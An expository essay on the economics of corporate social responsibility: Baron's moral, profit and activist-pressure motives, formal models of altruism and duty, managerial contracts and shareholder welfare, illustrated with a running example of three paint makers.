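# Moral and strategic motives for corporate social responsibility: formal models of activist pressure and the case of AI developers

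## Three reasons a firm may behave responsibly

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does, beyond what the law requires, to benefit other people or limit the harm it causes them. *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Kitzmueller and Shimshack, 2012) reports that more than half of the Fortune Global 250, a list of the world's largest companies, regularly publish CSR statements. Economists used to argue mainly about whether firms should do such things at all. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a business's only responsibility is to maximize profit, and that governments should look after the rest. Later work mostly asks why firms engage in CSR anyway. David Baron, a political economist at Stanford's business school, built many of the formal models that address this question, as well as models of the activists who try to change what firms do. The same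 question arises about companies that develop artificial intelligence, some of which profess a public mission.

Suppose three paint makers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each stop using a solvent that harms the decorators who breathe it. The solvent is legal, and replacing it costs each company $4 million a year. Alder made the change because customers pay more for solvent-free paint, bringing in an extra $5 million. Birch's managers made it because they think it wrong to sell something that makes people ill, and they took the $4 million out of profit. Cedar made it after an environmental group threatened a boycott that would have cost the company $6 million. An inspector who toured the three factories could not tell why each company had made the change.

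The three companies match the three motives that Baron (2001) distinguished in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*: profit maximization, altruism and the response to an activist's threat. He used them to explain what he called corporate redistribution, in which a firm directs resources to people outside it, here the decorators. The motives also affect competitors. When the group forces a new cost on Cedar alone, Cedar's rivals gain an advantage they did nothing to earn.

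### Conduct and motive

Corporate social performance (CSP) refers to what a firm does, whatever its motive. Baron, Maretno Harjoto and Hoje Jo set two conditions for it, quoted in *The economics and politics of corporate social performance* (2009), a summary of their study by the business school TIAS. The activity must go beyond what law and regulation require, and it must either provide a public good (such as clean air, which benefits people whether or not they pay) or redistribute resources privately. All three paint makers meet both conditions.

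In Baron's strict sense, CSR is CSP that a firm undertakes out of moral duty, because he takes "responsibility" to mean duty. Only Birch practises it. In the 2001 paper he wrote that "both motivation and performance are required for actions to receive the CSR label". Kitzmueller and Shimshack quote this line but disagree. They define CSR as any social or environmental conduct beyond legal requirements, and consider the motive only to work out which mechanism produced the conduct. By their definition, Alder, Birch and Cedar all practise CSR.

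It matters little which definition of CSR prevails, provided a writer makes clear which one is meant, and CSP is the safer term when the motive is unknown. Baron did not always keep to his strict definition. Kitzmueller and Shimshack credit him with the phrase "strategic CSR" for CSP that a firm undertakes because it is profitable, including as insurance against activists, which would not count as CSR under that definition. *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron 2016) later used CSR broadly to include what firms do to keep activists away.

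The distinction is firmer than the words used for it. Bastianutti (2011), in *Meeting with David Baron and introducing private politics*, reports a lecture in Paris in which Baron asked whether a firm that regulates itself, meaning that it adopts a standard without a government imposing it, is being responsible or responsive. Baron has modelled both. Baron (2010), in *Morally Motivated Self-Regulation*, models responsible firms, such as Birch, starting from people with altruistic moral preferences. Baron, in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, models responsive firms, such as Cedar, starting from an activist who makes a demand and threatens a campaign, and a firm that regulates itself to prevent or soften the campaign.

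Real firms are harder to sort by motive. The Paris lecture gave Unilever's departure from Bulgaria over corruption and Google's stand on censorship in China as examples of morally motivated conduct, though Bastianutti remarks that neither was free of economic motives. She reports that Baron himself thinks most CSP is strategic. The oil company BP may also have had mixed motives. Its chief executive, John Browne, said in 1997 that companies should take a share of responsibility for the planet's future, and BP set a target of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent. One of his assistants explained that petrol costs much the same everywhere, so drivers choose partly by what they think of the company. Baron (2003) adds in *Going Head to Head*, an article for general readers, that BP also hoped to ward off activist campaigns. Conscience, the wish to attract customers and fear of a boycott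 could all have led BP to set the target, and the target alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

Kitzmueller and Shimshack raise a different difficulty, that the three motives may really be two. Cedar weighed $4 million against $6 million just as Alder weighed $4 million against $5 million, so responding to a threat looks like another way of maximizing profit. This seems right as an account of what Cedar's managers want. Baron's (2009) *A Positive Theory of Moral Management, Social Pressure, and Corporate Social Performance* in fact models two kinds of firm. A morally managed firm has decision-makers who value CSP for its own sake and will give up some profit for it. A self-interested firm provides CSP only where doing so increases profit. Economists call a firm's actual motive its type.

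Social pressure can then fall on either type of firm. Birch could receive the same letter as Cedar, and whether it does depends partly on whether the public can tell moral conduct from strategic conduct. This is a good reason to keep treating threats separately. Alder's extra revenue comes from thousands of customers, most of whom are just buying paint, whereas Cedar's threat comes from one organization that chose Cedar, chose what to ask for, and can ask for more next year.

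### Private politics

Baron calls what happened to Cedar private politics, an attempt to change a firm's conduct by dealing with the firm directly, without making or enforcing law. In public politics, a group instead lobbies a legislature or petitions a regulator. An activist in this literature is usually an organization, such as Greenpeace, that pursues a social cause through private or public politics.

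Coca-Cola faced the private kind of pressure in 2000. The company was sponsoring the Sydney Olympics, and its drinks machines used hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that Greenpeace said contributed to global warming. Greenpeace launched a boycott rather than asking the Australian government to ban the gases. It also produced a poster of Coca-Cola's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged the public to print it and paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens Olympics. Greenpeace had no legal power over the company. On Baron's account, an activist's influence comes from the possibility that the public will take its side.

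Baron and Diermeier (2007) model a campaign as a demand, a reward promised if the firm meets it, and a harm threatened if the firm refuses. The reward may be zero. The draft of their paper, *Strategic Activism And Nonmarket Strategy* (2006), states that a self-interested firm accepts if its profit after meeting the demand, plus the reward, is at least as great as its profit under its existing practice minus the harm. Cedar would lose $4 million by accepting and $6 million by refusing, so it accepts.

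A firm's baseline conduct is the CSP it would provide if there were no activist. Its concession is the change it makes from that baseline because of a campaign or the threat of one, and this measures what the activist achieved. Alder and Birch would have removed the solvent anyway, so their concession is zero, while Cedar's whole change is a concession. If the environmental group published a list of solvent-free paint makers and took credit for all three, it would overstate its influence by a factor of three.

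A firm's baseline conduct is what it would do without activist pressure, and what it was doing just before a campaign is a poor guide to this. Baron's 2016 paper argues that activists threaten many more firms than they can target, and that many of these firms regulate themselves in advance even though each has only a modest chance of being targeted. Such a firm may have made its concession years before any activist contacted it. A before-and-after comparison would miss that concession and mistake the firm's response to pressure for a moral choice.

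Private politics is sometimes cooperative. By 1990 McDonald's had agreed, under pressure from one environmental group, to replace its foam sandwich boxes. Another group, Environmental Defense, had criticized the company's recycling plans, and the group's president invited the head of McDonald's American business to talk. They set up a joint task force, which in 1991 identified 40 steps to cut solid waste by 80 percent. As Bastianutti points out, Baron's early papers concentrated on conflict, although such partnerships were already common. In the Paris lecture, Baron said that campaigning organizations had become less confrontational and that some now drew on their expertise.

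### What a model is, and what an equilibrium is

Most claims in this literature about who concedes what come from formal models. A formal model specifies the parties, the choices open to each, the order in which they choose, and what each knows and wants. The modeler then deduces what the parties will do. The model omits nearly everything else about them, but a reader who disagrees with a conclusion can trace it to the assumption that produced it.

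In a simple model of Cedar's story, the environmental group moves first and either demands that Cedar remove the solvent or does nothing. Cedar then either agrees, which costs it $4 million, or refuses. If Cedar refuses, the group either runs the boycott, which costs Cedar $6 million and the group $1 million, or drops the demand. Suppose also that running the boycott is worth $2 million to the group, because other companies that see it will take the group's next demand more seriously.

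Such a model is solved backwards, starting with the last choice. If Cedar refuses, the group does better by running the boycott than by dropping it, since $2 million is more than $1 million. Cedar can foresee this and would rather lose $4 million than $6 million, so it agrees. The group can foresee that too, so it makes the demand. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no party could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. Working backwards also rules out threats that a party would not be willing to carry out. If the group's reputation had been worth only half a million dollars to it, Cedar would have recognized the threat as a bluff and refused.

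In this equilibrium the boycott never takes place, but the threat of it is the only reason Cedar changed its paint. Kitzmueller and Shimshack describe the same result in the theory of private politics, where activists make only realistic demands, firms agree to them in advance and boycotts remain threats. Baron compares this to the presidential veto, which is rarely used but still matters because Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind.

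The result depends on the model's assumptions. In Baron's 2016 model, a firm must decide how much to regulate itself before it knows whether an activist will target it. For the most vulnerable firms, being certain of avoiding a campaign is expensive. Some of them take the risk and activists target a few, so campaigns do occur in equilibrium.

### Why motive matters when conduct is the same

Even if the air in the three factories is equally clean, the managers' motives matter because they predict what each company will do when circumstances change.

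If the environmental group runs out of money, Cedar loses its reason to use the expensive replacement and will return to the old solvent unless switching back is itself costly. Alder is safe from this but exposed to changes in its customers' tastes. Birch would keep using the replacement in either case. Kitzmueller's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility*, models this difference. In the model, the cost of CSR varies from year to year while a firm's culture stays fixed, so consumers prefer to buy from a firm with a culture of responsibility because they expect its good conduct to last. They cannot observe the culture, however, and have to guess at it from the firm's conduct. The model assumes, rather than shows, that culture stays fixed. Managers leave and companies change hands, and a moral motive that belongs to particular people may leave with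 them.

A firm's motive can affect what it does when nobody is watching. Activists threaten a firm with bad publicity, but they can only publicize what they find out. Suppose Cedar has a second plant abroad that makes unbranded paint for industrial buyers. A self-interested Cedar has no reason to change anything there until somebody visits. Birch's managers object to the harm itself, so they would also want to protect the lungs of decorators abroad. If they cared about looking good rather than doing right, they would leave Birch's foreign plant in the same state as Cedar's.

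If Birch's managers see convincing evidence that the replacement is worse for decorators than the solvent was, they have reason to switch back. Cedar's managers might find the same evidence just as convincing but be unable to act on it, because Cedar's protection depends on what the group and its supporters think.

In 1995 Shell's British company planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy of about 14,500 tons, in deep water. Greenpeace activists occupied it, and during the boycott that followed, Shell's German petrol sales fell by 20 to 30 percent. The chairman of Shell Germany told Greenpeace that, according to studies, deep-sea disposal was best for the environment. Greenpeace's negotiator replied that the ordinary motorist would not understand the technical details, and knew only that he would be fined for throwing a can into a lake. Shell abandoned the plan that June.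 It did not return to it even after an article in *Nature* soon judged that sinking the buoy would probably have had little effect on the environment, and Greenpeace apologized for estimating that there were 5,000 tons of oil sludge on board, against Shell's figure of about 100.

The Shell episode shows that pressure and argument influence a firm separately, and that a firm under enough pressure will do what the activist's supporters think right, whatever its own managers think. It doesn't prove that Shell's managers lacked moral concern. They may well have believed that sinking the buoy was right and abandoned the plan because the boycott was costing too much. A morally managed firm could have done the same.

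Finally, suppose the price of the replacement rises from $4 million to $7 million a year. Alder's customers cover only $5 million of that, so Alder goes back to the solvent. Cedar does the same and risks the boycott, which at $6 million is now cheaper than the replacement. Birch may well continue, but managers who gave up $4 million without much discussion might refuse to give up $40 million. Where they would stop depends on how much weight they give to a decorator's health against a dollar of profit, so predicting it requires a numerical value for that weight.

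## How a moral motive is written into a model of the firm

Birch's managers gave up $4 million a year to stop using a harmful solvent. To predict what they would do if the change meant giving up $7 million a year, or if a rival made the same change, a model needs an objective function, which is a formula that scores every choice open to the firm by what its managers care about. The model assumes that the firm makes the choice with the highest score. A self-interested firm's score is its profit, while a morally managed firm's score also reflects some moral concern. The morally managed firm's predicted behaviour depends a great deal on how the modeller writes that concern into the formula.

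Suppose Birch used 400 tonnes of the solvent a year. Let x be the amount it removes, in hundreds of tonnes, and let the cost be cx²/2, so each tonne costs more to remove than the last. If c is $0.5 million, removing all 400 tonnes costs $4 million, which is what Birch paid.

### Warm glow

The simplest formula gives the managers satisfaction from their own contribution, whatever anyone else does. The economist James Andreoni named this motive "warm glow" in 1989, in work on why people give to charity. The firm maximizes

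profit − cx²/2 + mx

where m is the value in dollars that the managers put on each 100 tonnes. Removing a little more costs cx per 100 tonnes, so Birch goes on until cx equals m, and chooses x = m/c. A value of $2 million for m gives 400 tonnes, as in the story.

If the cost of full removal rises to $7 million, c becomes $0.875 million and x falls to about 2.3. Birch resumes using more than 40 percent of the solvent it had replaced and spends about $2.3 million, less than before. If it had to replace all of the solvent or none, it would pay the $7 million, because it values full removal at $8 million. It would replace none if the cost rose above $8 million.

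Now suppose customers also pay the firm r dollars extra for each 100 tonnes. The firm then chooses x = (m + r)/c, so a firm with no moral motive whose customers pay $2 million extra per 100 tonnes makes the same choice as Birch. The two firms differ in what they would have earned without CSR. Kitzmueller asks whether CSR sacrifices this "counterfactual" profit. CSR always costs money, but a firm sacrifices profit only if it would have earned more without it.

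### Pure altruism

A pure altruist cares about the decorators' health and is indifferent to who protects it. If other firms remove y hundred tonnes, Birch now maximizes

profit − cx²/2 + V(x + y)

where V is the value its managers put on the total reduction. Suppose the same decorators use paint from several makers, and heavy exposure does the most damage, so that each further reduction matters less. Let the managers value the next 100 tonnes at 4 − 0.5(x + y) million dollars. Setting this equal to the cost of removing a little more, 0.5x, gives x = 4 − y/2.

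Acting alone, an altruistic Birch removes 400 tonnes, the same as a warm-glow Birch. When a rival removes 400 tonnes, the altruistic Birch cuts back to 200, for a total of 600. A warm-glow Birch would stay at 400, for a total of 800. If other firms remove 800 tonnes, the altruistic Birch removes none.

The altruist cuts back only because further reductions are worth less and less. If every tonne mattered equally, it would ignore its rivals too. If instead the value fell but every tonne cost the same to remove, Birch would cut back by one tonne for each tonne that others removed, so the total would not change. Andreoni had shown in 1988 that if people cared only about the total, almost nobody in a large population would give to a public good. Many people do give, which is a good reason to include some warm glow in the formula. He called the mixture of the two motives impure altruism.

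Warm glow isn't always better for the decorators, though. Suppose a customer orders solvent-based paint, and a rival will fill the order if Birch refuses. Refusing would protect nobody, so a purely altruistic Birch takes the order. A warm-glow Birch may refuse because refusing feels good, even though the decorators will breathe the same fumes. An observer would probably mistake the warm-glow Birch for the purely altruistic one.

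### Duty

A duty instead limits what the firm may do. Birch maximizes profit, but only among choices that meet a fixed standard, say x of at least 4. It removes 400 tonnes whether the cost is $4 million or $7 million and whatever its rivals do. It removes more only if doing so raises profit. Managers who would meet the standard at $7 million but abandon it at $40 million have a large m, or a duty with an exception for ruinous cost, rather than a fixed duty.

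Baron defines CSR by moral duty, but the preferences in his models are mostly ones that people trade off against money. In his 2008 paper shareholders get a warm glow, and in his 2010 paper citizens have altruistic preferences. Such preferences make the mathematics easier and are probably closer to how most managers behave. But the models are of little use for studying a firm that would rather close than do something it considers wrong.

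### Reciprocity and distance

In Baron's 2010 model, altruism is reciprocal, so people's concern for others depends on others doing their part. It is also stronger towards people who are close to them in socioeconomic terms. A much simpler formula than his shows both effects:

profit − cx²/2 + sqmx

Here s measures how close the firm's decision-makers are to the people they would help, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is the share of a fair contribution that others make, up to a maximum of 1. If a fair contribution is 400 tonnes and the decorators are close (s = 1), Birch removes nothing when others do nothing and 400 tonnes when they do their share.

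The four motives give these predictions for the tonnes Birch removes:

| Motive | Others remove 0 | Others remove 200 | Others remove 400 | Others remove 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Pure altruism | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Duty | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Reciprocal altruism | 0 | 200 | 400 | 400 |

When a rival improves, a pure altruist does less and a reciprocal altruist does more. A firm's response to a rival's improvement can't show whether it acts from warm glow or duty, but its response to a change in cost can.

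Distance affects how much Birch does abroad. Suppose it has a similar plant in a poor country whose decorators its managers have never met, so that s is 0.25, and that other firms there do half their share. Birch then removes only 50 tonnes. A reliable label that brought the other firms up to their full share would raise this to 100 tonnes, which is what Birch would do if its concern were unconditional. In Baron's model, too, labels and certification expand self-regulation, but never beyond what unconditional altruism would produce.

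Enforcement can increase self-regulation further. If an organization could impose a penalty of $0.5 million for each 100 tonnes left in the paint, Birch would remove 200 tonnes abroad. In Baron's model, for-profit enforcers are more aggressive than nonprofit ones, and social pressure from campaigning groups also widens self-regulation. Pressure therefore has an effect even among people with moral preferences, because they care less when the harm is distant or when other people neglect it.

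### Whose conscience it is

All these formulas treat Birch as one person. That is accurate if a founder owns the whole company and runs it, because the founder then both holds the value m and pays for acting on it. In most large companies, the people who make decisions are different from the people who pay for them.

Suppose a hired manager's pay falls by one cent for every dollar of profit the company loses. Removing all 400 tonnes costs the shareholders $4 million and the manager $40,000. She will choose to do it if she values each 100 tonnes at $20,000, whereas an owner-manager would have to value it at $2 million. The two companies look equally moral from outside, even though the hired manager needs a much weaker moral motive because she is mostly spending the shareholders' money.

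Baron (2008), in *Managerial contracting and corporate social responsibility*, models shareholders who choose how to pay a manager. The manager then decides how much the firm spends on social causes, and the stock market prices that spending. Baron gives three reasons a contract might account for social performance. Consumers may reward the firm for it, the manager may care about it personally, or the firm may attract shareholders who want it.

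In the model, the more consumers reward CSP, the more strongly the manager's pay should depend on both CSP and profit. When shareholders feel more warm glow, they tie pay more strongly to CSP but leave the link to profit unchanged, because they want the manager to do more good and still run the factory well. With such a contract, a firm can behave morally even if its manager cares only about her salary.

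The same model is a reason to be cautious about studies that compare firms' profits with their social spending. Baron predicts that where consumers reward CSP, firms with abler managers will have both higher operating profits and higher social spending in good times. In bad times the correlation between profits and social spending is negative, except among firms with very low-ability managers in very bad times, where it is zero. A researcher who sampled only good times could conclude that social spending raises profits, when both were partly the result of good management.

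### Workers who share the mission

Employees' values can change which actions are profitable for a company, even though employees rarely decide what it does. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak model an employer and a worker who may both value a project's success for reasons other than money. They call whatever makes people value that success the organization's mission. It may be what the organization does, how it does it, or who runs it.

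The project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort, a number between 0 and 1, is the probability of success. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage and a bonus for success. The worker's disutility from effort is half its square, so she chooses effort equal to the bonus plus her motivation, the value she herself puts on success. If her other job prospects are poor and the employer values success more than she does, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between their valuations.

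Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3. A worker who also values success itself at 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and supplies effort of 0.4. Before paying the fixed wage, the employer expects to keep 0.09 with the first worker and 0.16 with the second. Across mission-oriented organizations, then, smaller bonuses go with harder work, even though a larger bonus would make any given worker try harder.

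An employer who cares only about profit could adopt a mission because of these figures. If workers care about how the company makes its paint, removing the solvent may pay for itself through smaller bonuses and greater effort. That would be strategic CSR, with the moral concern coming from the employees. But if workers want an employer who shares their values, one known to care only about profit can't motivate them by removing the solvent.

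An employer and its workers may also want different missions. Besley and Ghatak give the example of a school whose curriculum can be more or less religious. In a simple version where the two sides can write the mission into a contract, the employer does best with a mission halfway between its own ideal and the teacher's. The compromise raises effort and lowers the bonus, though both sides would do better if they had wanted the same mission from the start. If the employer can change the mission after hiring, motivated people may refuse to join or may lose their motivation after joining. Besley and Ghatak use this danger of "mission drift" to argue for trustees who safeguard the mission and for a leader who believes in it.

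When firms compete for staff, a mission-oriented employer has to offer larger bonuses to keep its people as profit-seeking firms become more productive, though its bonuses remain smaller than theirs. The hospital studies that Besley and Ghatak cite fit this pattern. For-profit hospitals used performance bonuses for managers more than nonprofit hospitals did, and as managed care made American health care more competitive, nonprofit hospitals tied top managers' pay more closely to economic performance.

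The 2005 model takes each worker's motivation as given. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, instead start with a population of workers, some motivated and some selfish, and add socialization. If motivation can change this way, a company can't count on the conscience of its current staff to last.

### Long-run profit, delegation and insiders

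Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010) presents three views of responsible corporate behavior, which differ in who wants it and who pays for it.

The first view is that responsible conduct raises long-run profit, which requires no moral motive. Managers who focus on the next quarter's results may keep using a cheap solvent that will bring lawsuits and a ruined reputation in ten years, and CSR corrects their short-sightedness. Some evidence supports this view. Using a database of contracts that tie executives' pay to CSR, Flammer, Hong and Minor (2018) found that adopting them led to a longer-term orientation, more social and environmental initiatives, lower emissions and higher firm value. However, higher firm value doesn't prove that profits rose, because some investors may enjoy owning a responsible company and bid up its shares anyway.

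On the second view, which Bénabou and Tirole call delegated philanthropy, customers, employees or investors want to do good and use the company as their agent. A customer who wants to protect decorators could post each of them a mask, but it is far easier to pay a little more for paint from a company that has removed the solvent. The moral motive and the money both come from the customers, so the company may lose nothing and can be entirely self-interested in the terms used here. Investors who accept a lower return are harder to classify, and whether they bear the cost depends on what they paid for their shares.

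The third view is that insiders (managers or directors) start the philanthropy because they want to support a cause with the company's money. Friedman objected to this conduct. This is the only one of the three views in which the decision-makers must care about the cause themselves, so it overlaps most with Baron's morally managed firm. The overlap makes it harder to see moral management as plainly admirable, and it makes some cases hard to classify.

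### Cases on the boundary

A manager might remove the solvent because she enjoys the praise. Her firm isn't self-interested in the strict sense, because she gives up profit, but it isn't morally managed either, because she doesn't value CSP for its own sake. In a formula, her satisfaction depends on what her audience sees and admires, so she would choose a new recycling logo over cleaner air if newspapers praised the logo more. It seems best to treat praise as a benefit the manager receives at the shareholders' expense, and to expect her firm to follow its audience much as Alder follows its customers.

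Bénabou and Tirole count concern for one's image, including one's self-image, among the ordinary motives for generosity, alongside altruism and material reward. A manager who wants to think well of herself will remove the solvent even where nobody can see it. This makes her very hard to distinguish from someone motivated by warm glow, and there may be no difference worth modelling. Whether outsiders can distinguish her from the manager who wants praise is a separate question about signalling.

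Another manager loves opera and gives $4 million of the company's money to an opera house. The gift goes beyond the law and supports a social cause, so it counts as CSP, and he values it for its own sake. Yet he may put no value on preventing solvent from damaging a decorator's lungs, in which case his m is large for opera and zero for solvent. An environmental group that expected the company to be sympathetic because of its generosity would be disappointed. A firm is morally managed with respect to particular causes, so a model that gives it a single m covers only one cause at a time.

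The opera lover and Birch's managers are formally identical, because both spent shareholders' profit on something they valued. Most people would still see a difference, because Birch was reducing a harm that it caused itself, but that moral judgment can't be derived from the formula. Evidence can address whether shareholders object. If paying executives for social performance were mostly a way for them to indulge themselves, it should be most common where shareholders have little power. *Corporate Governance and Executive Compensation for Corporate Social Responsibility* instead reports that firms with more shareholder-friendly governance were more likely to offer such pay. However, that finding covers only good works that a board has agreed to reward, and a board may never be asked to reward gifts to a manager's favourite opera house.

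Finally, altruists who own a company may have good reason to tell its manager to maximize profit. If keeping the solvent saves $4 million, and a charity could prevent as much illness elsewhere as the solvent causes for $1 million, a pure altruist would keep the solvent, take the dividend and give it away. If treating the sick decorators would cost $10 million, the same owner would want the solvent removed. An owner with a duty not to harm people would want it removed in either case.

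The company is self-interested as long as the instruction stands, however kind its owners are. Their values affect its conduct only if they influence the person who makes the decisions, for example through a contract, a vote or the choice of manager. Chaigneau (2018) notes that responsible investors who want both profit and corporate social performance should, following Baron's 2008 paper, reward managers for both. In practice, managers' incentives are mostly shares and stock options, and chief executives' pay has much the same structure in socially responsible firms. Those firms may be choosing managers who already share their owners' values and so don't need a bonus to act on them. Otherwise, the owners' values are affecting the company less than the owners think.

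## Who pays for a firm's conscience, and whether competition removes it

Birch's managers gave up $4 million a year to protect decorators, and most of that money belonged to shareholders. Milton Friedman objected to this kind of conduct in a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued, as Hart and Zingales recount in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), that an executive is the owners' employee and should run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who gives up profit for a social cause is spending the owners' money, and they could have spent it on the cause themselves.

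But Friedman added that an executive exercises a separate social responsibility only if he spends shareholders' money "in a different way than they would have spent it" (quoted in Morgan and Tumlinson, *Corporate Provision of Public Goods*, 2019). If Birch's shareholders would have spent the same $4 million on protecting decorators, they have little reason to complain.

### Investors who would have given anyway

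Joshua Graff Zivin and Arthur Small (2005) developed this possibility in *A Modigliani-Miller Theory of Altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility*. Modigliani and Miller had shown that, under ideal conditions, a company's value doesn't depend on how much it borrows, because investors can offset its borrowing in their own accounts. Investors can similarly offset a company's generosity by giving less themselves.

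Suppose Birch has a million shares and will operate for one more year. It would earn $20 million with the solvent and earns $16 million without it. An investor plans to spend $6 on protecting decorators for every share she owns. A share in an otherwise identical company that keeps the solvent pays her $20, of which she gives $6 and keeps $14. A share in Birch pays her $16. She counts the $4 Birch has already spent toward her $6, gives the other $2 and again keeps $14. She will therefore pay $20 for either share.

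An investor who cares only about money would pay only $16 for a share in Birch, but he can buy something else. The price stays at $20 as long as investors like her have enough money to own the whole company and each of them wanted to give at least $4 a share. Someone who had planned to give only $1 would think Birch gives too much and offer less.

These investors must also regard Birch's spending as a perfect substitute for their own giving, valuing a dollar from either source equally. Bastianutti quotes Baron's version of this condition, in which an investor can reproduce the returns from a responsible firm with "a linear combination of personal giving and shareholdings in profit-maximizing firms". A share in Birch is then equivalent to an ordinary share plus a $4 donation.

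This benefits Birch, but the decorators get $6 of protection per share either way, because the investor cuts her own giving by exactly what Birch spends. Kaul and Luo (2015), in *The Economic Case for CSR*, find a related danger when a company and a nonprofit compete for supporters' money. The company can benefit both its shareholders and the people it is supposed to help only if its efforts differ enough from the nonprofit's. Otherwise, it can still profit from CSR, but at the expense of those people.

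### The founder's loss

Investors may value a company's gift less than their own, perhaps because they prefer a different cause or enjoy giving personally. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Social Entrepreneurship*, Baron (2007) shows that CSR is costly when it is an imperfect substitute for personal giving, and asks who bears the cost.

Suppose the investor counts each dollar that Birch spends as 75 cents of her own giving. A share is then worth $16 in cash plus $3 in giving to her, or $19. If Birch's founder announces the policy before selling the company, she receives $19 million instead of $20 million. The buyers lose nothing, because the lower price compensates them. The founder bears the whole $1 million loss, even though she may own no shares by the time Birch replaces the solvent.

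In this example the decorators do gain, because the investor now gives $3 a share of her own on top of Birch's $4, raising spending on the decorators from $6 to $7 a share. The total increase is $1 million, the same amount the founder lost.

Baron gives two reasons why a social entrepreneur, a founder with a social purpose, might accept such a loss. She may get a warm glow from creating the firm, or she may want to offer people a combination of investment and giving that they couldn't otherwise get. She also does more strategic CSR than a profit-maximizer would. For example, if customers pay extra for solvent-free paint, she keeps removing solvent beyond the point where removing another tonne costs more than it earns, which is where a profit-maximizer would stop.

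The size of the discount depends on investors' preferences, which experiments can measure. In *Do Investors Care About Corporate Externalities?*, participants were willing to pay 70 cents more for a share in a company that gave one more dollar per share to charity. At that rate, Birch's shares would sell for $18.80, and its founder would lose $1.2 million. People may be less generous with their retirement savings than in an experiment, which would make the discount larger.

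Taxes can reduce the discount or even turn it into a premium. If dividends are taxed at 25%, an investor who receives a $4 dividend has only $3 left to give, whereas the company can spend the whole $4 on the cause. Morgan and Tumlinson cite Graff Zivin and Small for this argument in favor of corporate giving.

Now suppose Birch's managers announce the change after investors have paid $20 a share. The price falls to $19, and whoever owns the shares that day loses $1 on each, whether or not they sell. Later buyers pay $19 and lose nothing. If hardly any investors care about decorators, the price falls to $16 and the owners lose the full $4 million. Baron argues that Friedman's objection applies to surprises like this. It is much weaker against a policy that investors knew about when they bought, whether the company makes paint or develops AI.

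Many cases fall in between. If investors had thought there was an even chance that Birch would replace the solvent, they would have paid about $19.50 a share. The founder would then have lost 50 cents a share at the sale, and the shareholders would have lost another 50 cents when the managers announced the change.

The discount also creates a takeover risk for Birch after the sale. Someone who buys the company for $19 million and brings back the solvent owns a company worth $20 million. A founder who wants her policy to last therefore needs protection against takeovers as well as sympathetic investors.

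### Shareholders who want more than profit

Morgan and Tumlinson show why shareholders who care about a cause might prefer the company to pursue it for them, whereas Friedman assumed they could do so just as well on their own. Suppose a company has 100 equal shareholders, each of whom gets 3 cents' worth of satisfaction from every dollar spent on cleaner air. None of them would give a dollar of their own for that. But if the manager spends a dollar of profit on cleaner air, each shareholder loses only 1 cent and still gets 3 cents' worth of satisfaction, so they all want the manager to spend it.

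A company can also prevent harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. At the output that maximizes profit, the last tin of paint adds almost nothing to profit but does as much damage as any other. Shareholders who care about the damage do better by having the company make slightly less paint than by taking the maximum profit and paying to clean up. Morgan and Tumlinson assume that the manager's contract perfectly reflects what shareholders want, and they warn against taking some of their stronger results literally, including one that implies a carbon tax would be unnecessary.

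Hart and Zingales make a similar distinction. They accept Friedman's argument when it is applied to corporate charity, because a shareholder can donate the money herself, but reject it where the profit and the harm are inseparable. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity ammunition magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who worry about such killings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it may be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling the magazines.

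In Hart and Zingales's model, a shareholder votes for the cleaner policy if the harm it prevents, times the weight she gives to harm to others relative to profit, exceeds the profit the firm loses. If Birch's solvent did $10 million of harm and replacing it cost $4 million, she would vote to replace it as long as that weight was more than 0.4. The number of shares she owns doesn't matter, because Hart and Zingales assume that she feels responsible for the harm only in proportion to her stake.

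They also assume that she feels responsible only for decisions she takes part in, so she will pay full price for shares in a company that already uses the solvent, even though she votes against using it. Share prices then reflect profit alone, so Birch is worth $16 million without the solvent and $20 million with it. A founder who commits Birch to the replacement before selling loses $4 million, compared with $1 million in the earlier example. A takeover also becomes more tempting, because the buyer gains $4 million by bringing the solvent back.

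The investor experiment casts some doubt on that assumption. Participants valued a company 90 cents less for each dollar of harm that its profits caused to a charity. But they saw the harm directly, while someone who owns shares in a thousand companies through a pension fund may never hear of the harm those companies cause. Investors' concern may therefore affect share prices less in practice than in the experiment.

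If prices don't convey what shareholders want, someone has to ask them, and Hart and Zingales propose doing so by having shareholders vote on company policy. They cite Trinity Church, a Walmart shareholder that tried to put forward a proposal requiring the board to oversee sales of especially dangerous products. They acknowledge that managers could use ethics as a cover for serving themselves. A vote on a particular policy gives managers less room to do this than general permission to act responsibly.

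Owners who want only to maximize a company's value can also gain by committing it to a broader mission. Albuquerque and Cabral (2022) model this in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*. In their model, the commitment changes what firms in the industry do and leaves shareholders better off.

### When a rival can sell for less

Birch also has to keep its customers. Suppose its 400 tonnes of solvent went into 4 million tins, 100 grams in each. A tin costs $10 to make with the solvent and $11 without it. If rivals keep using the solvent and competition drives the price down to $10, Birch must either lose a dollar on every solvent-free tin or sell none.

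Andrei Shleifer (2004) argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that it does. His examples, as Ponthière and Stevens recount in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2024), include child labour, the manipulation of company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. William Baumol had made a similar case in 1991. He argued that spending on a social cause puts a firm at the same disadvantage as waste does, because a rival that doesn't spend the money can charge less. Only a firm with some market power can afford such spending, unless it pays for itself.

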